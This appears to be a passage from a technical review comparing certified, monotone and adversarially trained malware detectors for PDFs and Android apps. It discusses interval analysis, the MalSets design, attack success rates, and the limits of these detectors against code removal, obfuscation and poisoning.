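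There are too many possible insertions to test individually, but interval analysis can bound their effect. Suppose a PDF's existing features contribute 4 to its malware score, and an attacker may insert two elements worth −1 and −2. The score must lie between 1 and 4, so no permitted insertion can make it negative. Interval analysis carries such ranges through every layer of the network. The final range may be wider than the true one but never narrower. Unlike PGD, interval analysis gives an upper limit on the loss for all permitted inputs. Training minimises the sum of that limit and the ordinary loss.

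The table gives the share of malicious test PDFs that the analysis proves will be detected after any permitted change. The monotone trees are decision trees whose combined score cannot fall when a PDF gains features.

| Training | Harmless PDFs flagged | Deletions in one branch | Insertions in one branch | Insertions anywhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 0.07% | 90.3% | 0% | 0% |
| Retrained on altered PDFs | 0.15% | 98.5% | 0% | 0% |
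| 100 monotone trees | 1.78% | 7.7% | 99.0% | 99.0% |
| Provable, one branch | 0.56% | 99.7% | 91.9% | 0% |
| Provable, one branch and all insertions | 1.89% | 99.0% | 99.0% | 89.0% |

A zero means only that robustness was not proven. The retrained network still caught 84.6% of malicious PDFs under a gradient attack limited to insertions in one branch. It is a weak example of adversarial training because it was trained on insertions and deletions of whole branches, without an inner attack.

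Chen and colleagues also tested attacks outside these limits, using real PDFs and checking that the altered files remained malicious. An evolutionary search eventually fooled the network with the one-branch guarantee on every file, but it had to change up to 3.6 times as many features as for the ordinary network. The monotone trees resisted that search but failed completely, within ten feature changes, when the attack moved the malicious code to another part of the file and deleted other elements. The last network in the table still caught 44% of the files after three weeks of a similar attack.

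Chen and colleagues argued that adversarial training had caused too many false alarms in earlier work, citing a 67% false alarm rate for the Android detectors of Grosse and colleagues. This seems to be a mistake, since 67% was the attack's success rate after training.

### Why a sum is vulnerable and a maximum is not

Linear detectors such as Drebin add up evidence from individual features, so harmless content can outweigh malicious content. If one malicious feature adds 3 to the score and each harmless feature subtracts 1, adding four harmless features lowers the score from 3 to −1. Herzog and colleagues show that the first layer of an ordinary neural network with yes-or-no inputs also computes a sum, adding up a learned list of numbers for every feature present.

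MalSets replaces the sum in four steps:

1. A text encoder, which developers had already trained for general use, turns each feature, such as the name of a permission, into 3,072 numbers.
2. A small network turns these into 200 values, called channels, none of which can be negative.
3. For each channel, the detector keeps only the highest value among all the app's features.
4. A final layer multiplies these maxima by weights that can't be negative, and adds them up.

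For an app with the set of features S, the malware score is

$$f(S)=b+\sum_{j=1}^{200} w_j\,\max_{s\in S}\phi_j(s),\qquad w_j\ge 0$$

where φⱼ(s) is the value of feature s in channel j, and b is a constant.

Taking the maximum does not by itself stop added content from lowering the score. Suppose the final layer subtracts the second of two channels from the first. The malicious feature has the values (3, 0) and each harmless one has (0, 1). Summing one malicious and four harmless features gives (3, 4), for a score of −1. Taking the maximum gives (3, 1), for a score of 2, so repeating the same harmless evidence no longer helps the attacker. But a single harmless feature with the values (0, 4) would still bring the score down to −1. MalSets prevents this because its final layer can't subtract.

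Herzog and colleagues' results agree. When they used the maximum without restricting the final layer, a white-box attack still fooled the detector on over 96% of the malware it had caught. A version that restricted the final layer and summed the non-negative channels was also immune to additions, but its clean F1 was 36.3, compared with 38.4 for MalSets.

The property that protects MalSets is called monotonicity. For any set of added features A,

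$$f(S\cup A)\ge f(S)$$

If adding features can never lower a detector's score, attacks that only add features cannot succeed, because an app that scores above the detection threshold stays above it. Any detector that stops all such attacks must never change its decision from malicious to benign when features are added, but its score may still fall, for example from 10 to 5 when the threshold is 0.

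*Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* (Gimenez, Sivaprasad and Fritz, 2025) proves that any robust detector can be rewritten as a monotone one after a suitable transformation of its features. Herzog and colleagues cite this as proof that monotonicity is necessary, which slightly overstates the theorem.

### Thirty months of Android apps

Herzog and colleagues compared detectors on Hypercube, a collection of 224,965 apps from Google Play, about a tenth of them malicious. They trained the detectors on apps from 2021, tuned settings on apps from the first half of 2022 and tested on apps from the 30 months from July 2022 to December 2024. Every month, they updated each detector using correct labels for 400 of the apps whose classifications were least certain.

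All five attacks insert pieces of code from harmless apps, up to 100 per app. Two choose pieces at random, and one of these uses only pieces that change the detector's input. EvadeDroid keeps a random piece only if it lowers the detector's score. AdvDroidZero uses the scores to guide its search and also adds permissions. The fifth, a white-box attack by Pierazzi and colleagues that Herzog and colleagues adapted to MalSets, always picks the piece that lowers the score most.

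The table gives F1 scores out of 100. "Attacked" means under the white-box attack. In the last column, the altered apps also replaced the originals in the monthly updates.

| Detector | Clean | Attacked | Attacked, with altered apps in updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drebin (linear) | 30.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Sec-SVM (linear, limited weights) | 26.9 | 0.0 | 5.5 |
| LightGBM (decision trees) | 38.1 | 0.0 | 9.1 |
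| DeepDrebin (neural network) | 37.5 | 0.0 | 17.4 |
| DRMD (reinforcement learning) | 43.6 | 0.0 | 32.3 |
| MalSets without the restriction | 48.1 | 2.3 | 36.7 |
| Drebin, monotone | 23.6 | 23.6 | 23.6 |
| Decision trees, monotone | 23.9 | 23.9 | 23.9 |
| DeepDrebin, monotone | 13.1 | 13.1 | 13.1 |
| MalSets | 38.4 | 38.4 | 38.4 |

None of the five attacks fooled any monotone detector. The guarantee covers every possible addition, so any success would have meant a software error. Against the other detectors, even the attack that chose pieces blindly succeeded 62.3% of the time on average. Herzog and colleagues calculated the attacks' effects on features without building the altered apps. In the *DroidBreaker* re-test, such edits often stopped apps from working, so some of the successes against ordinary detectors might not carry over to real apps.

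The comparison includes no detector trained with an inner attack. The last column is the closest substitute, because those detectors learned from attacked apps once a month. After these updates, the unrestricted version of MalSets scored 1.7 points below MalSets under attack, which could be due to variation between training runs. The gap grew to 8.1 points when the attacker kept adding code until the detector was confident that the app was harmless, which made the app less likely to be chosen for labelling.

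All these detectors perform poorly. An F1 of 38.4 could mean that a detector catches 38.4% of malware and that 38.4% of its alarms are correct.

### What monotonicity costs

A monotone detector can't count any feature as evidence that an app is harmless. If a harmless app has all the features of a malicious one plus others, it must score at least as high, so the detector can't flag the malware without also flagging the harmless app. Incer and colleagues built a monotone detector for Windows programs in 2018 and reported that the detection rate fell by about 13%.

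On Hypercube, the restriction lowered F1 by 37% for decision trees, 65% for DeepDrebin and 20% for MalSets. These losses can't be compared directly with the 13%, which was calculated with a different measure on different data. The linear Drebin detector lost 23% of its F1, only slightly more than MalSets, but its F1 was much lower to begin with.

MalSets has an advantage here because it uses every feature. The other detectors use a fixed list of 10,000 features, which covers only about 28% of those in a typical app. With a shorter list, a harmless app is more likely to appear to contain everything a malicious one does. Herzog and colleagues report that this affects 32% of malware with the fixed list and 3% with all features.

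To address the drawback of monotone detectors, Gimenez and colleagues selected 40 features of Windows programs that are hard to lower without the source code. A monotone detector is safe only if an attacker can't lower its features. Counts of imported functions are suitable, but the proportion of a certain byte in a program's text is not, because adding other text lowers it.

They also proposed ERDALT, a method for handling replacements. If an attacker swaps the Windows function CreateFile for CreateFileEx, the count of CreateFile falls, but the combined count of both stays the same. ERDALT learns such combinations from examples of attacks and passes them to a monotone detector. Like adversarial training, it depends on having the right examples. Its guarantee holds only if they include every kind of change the attacker can make, and each kind of change alters the features by the same amount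 in any program.

### Removing or disguising code

MalSets' guarantee holds only if every original feature remains. Attackers can break this condition by removing code or obfuscating it (rewriting it so that its purpose is harder to recognise). Herzog and colleagues exclude both from their threat model. They argue that removing malicious features without breaking an app is still an unsolved problem, but acknowledge that removal and obfuscation are feasible.

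Some of the strings MalSets uses as features are easy to change. An attacker could rent a new web address or rename a component. Jafari and Shameli-Sendi left package names and other easily changed features out of their tests for this reason. Taking the maximum may also make MalSets more sensitive to removal, because at most 200 features, one per channel, determine an app's score, and losing a few of them could lower it a great deal. Nobody has tested this, but the attack that moved malicious code inside PDFs shows how badly a monotone detector can fail when an attacker can delete content.

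The guarantee also doesn't prevent poisoning, in which an attacker tampers with the training data. The attacker could, for example, add malicious features to harmless apps so that the detector learns to ignore those features.

### Choosing between a constraint and training on examples

A built-in monotonicity constraint makes most sense when attackers mainly add content and can do so in many ways. Adversarial training depends on anticipating those ways, which can fail badly, as Bostani and colleagues' results with Drebin features show. When attackers can also remove or replace features, adversarial training can cover changes that monotonicity doesn't. ERDALT combines the two approaches.

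The choice also depends on what share of malware attackers alter. Linear interpolation between the clean and attacked scores on Hypercube gives a rough estimate. MalSets would overtake its unrestricted version if the white-box attacker altered more than about a fifth of malware. If the unrestricted version were also trained on attacked apps every month, the break-even point would be between 50% and 85%, depending on how far the attacker went. This assumes that the monthly training does not lower performance on clean apps, but Herzog and colleagues did not measure whether it does.

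Both approaches perform worse on new malware. In the first half of 2022, MalSets had an F1 of 76.9 and its unrestricted version 79.3. Over the next 30 months, they averaged 38.4 and 48.1 despite the monthly updates. The scores for early 2022 are somewhat inflated because Herzog and colleagues used data from those months to choose the settings. Even so, the F1 lost to the constraint seems to have grown over time, from 2.4 points to 9.7.

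Jafari and Shameli-Sendi split apps from 2011 to 2018 at random between training and testing, so they did not test their adversarially trained detectors on apps from a later period than the training data. Their clean accuracies of 94% to 96% are therefore weak evidence of how such detectors would perform on newer malware.

New features are part of the difficulty, as 85% of the distinct features in Hypercube's later apps never appeared in 2021. A detector with a fixed feature list can't use them, even after adversarial training on that list. MalSets can process new features through its text encoder, although it may not recognise them as malicious. The encoder dates from 2024, so it might have given the detector information about later malware, but three older encoders worked about as well in the unrestricted version.

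One advantage of MalSets over adversarial training is that its guarantee against added content holds after every update, because the guarantee depends on the detector's design rather than on what it has learned.
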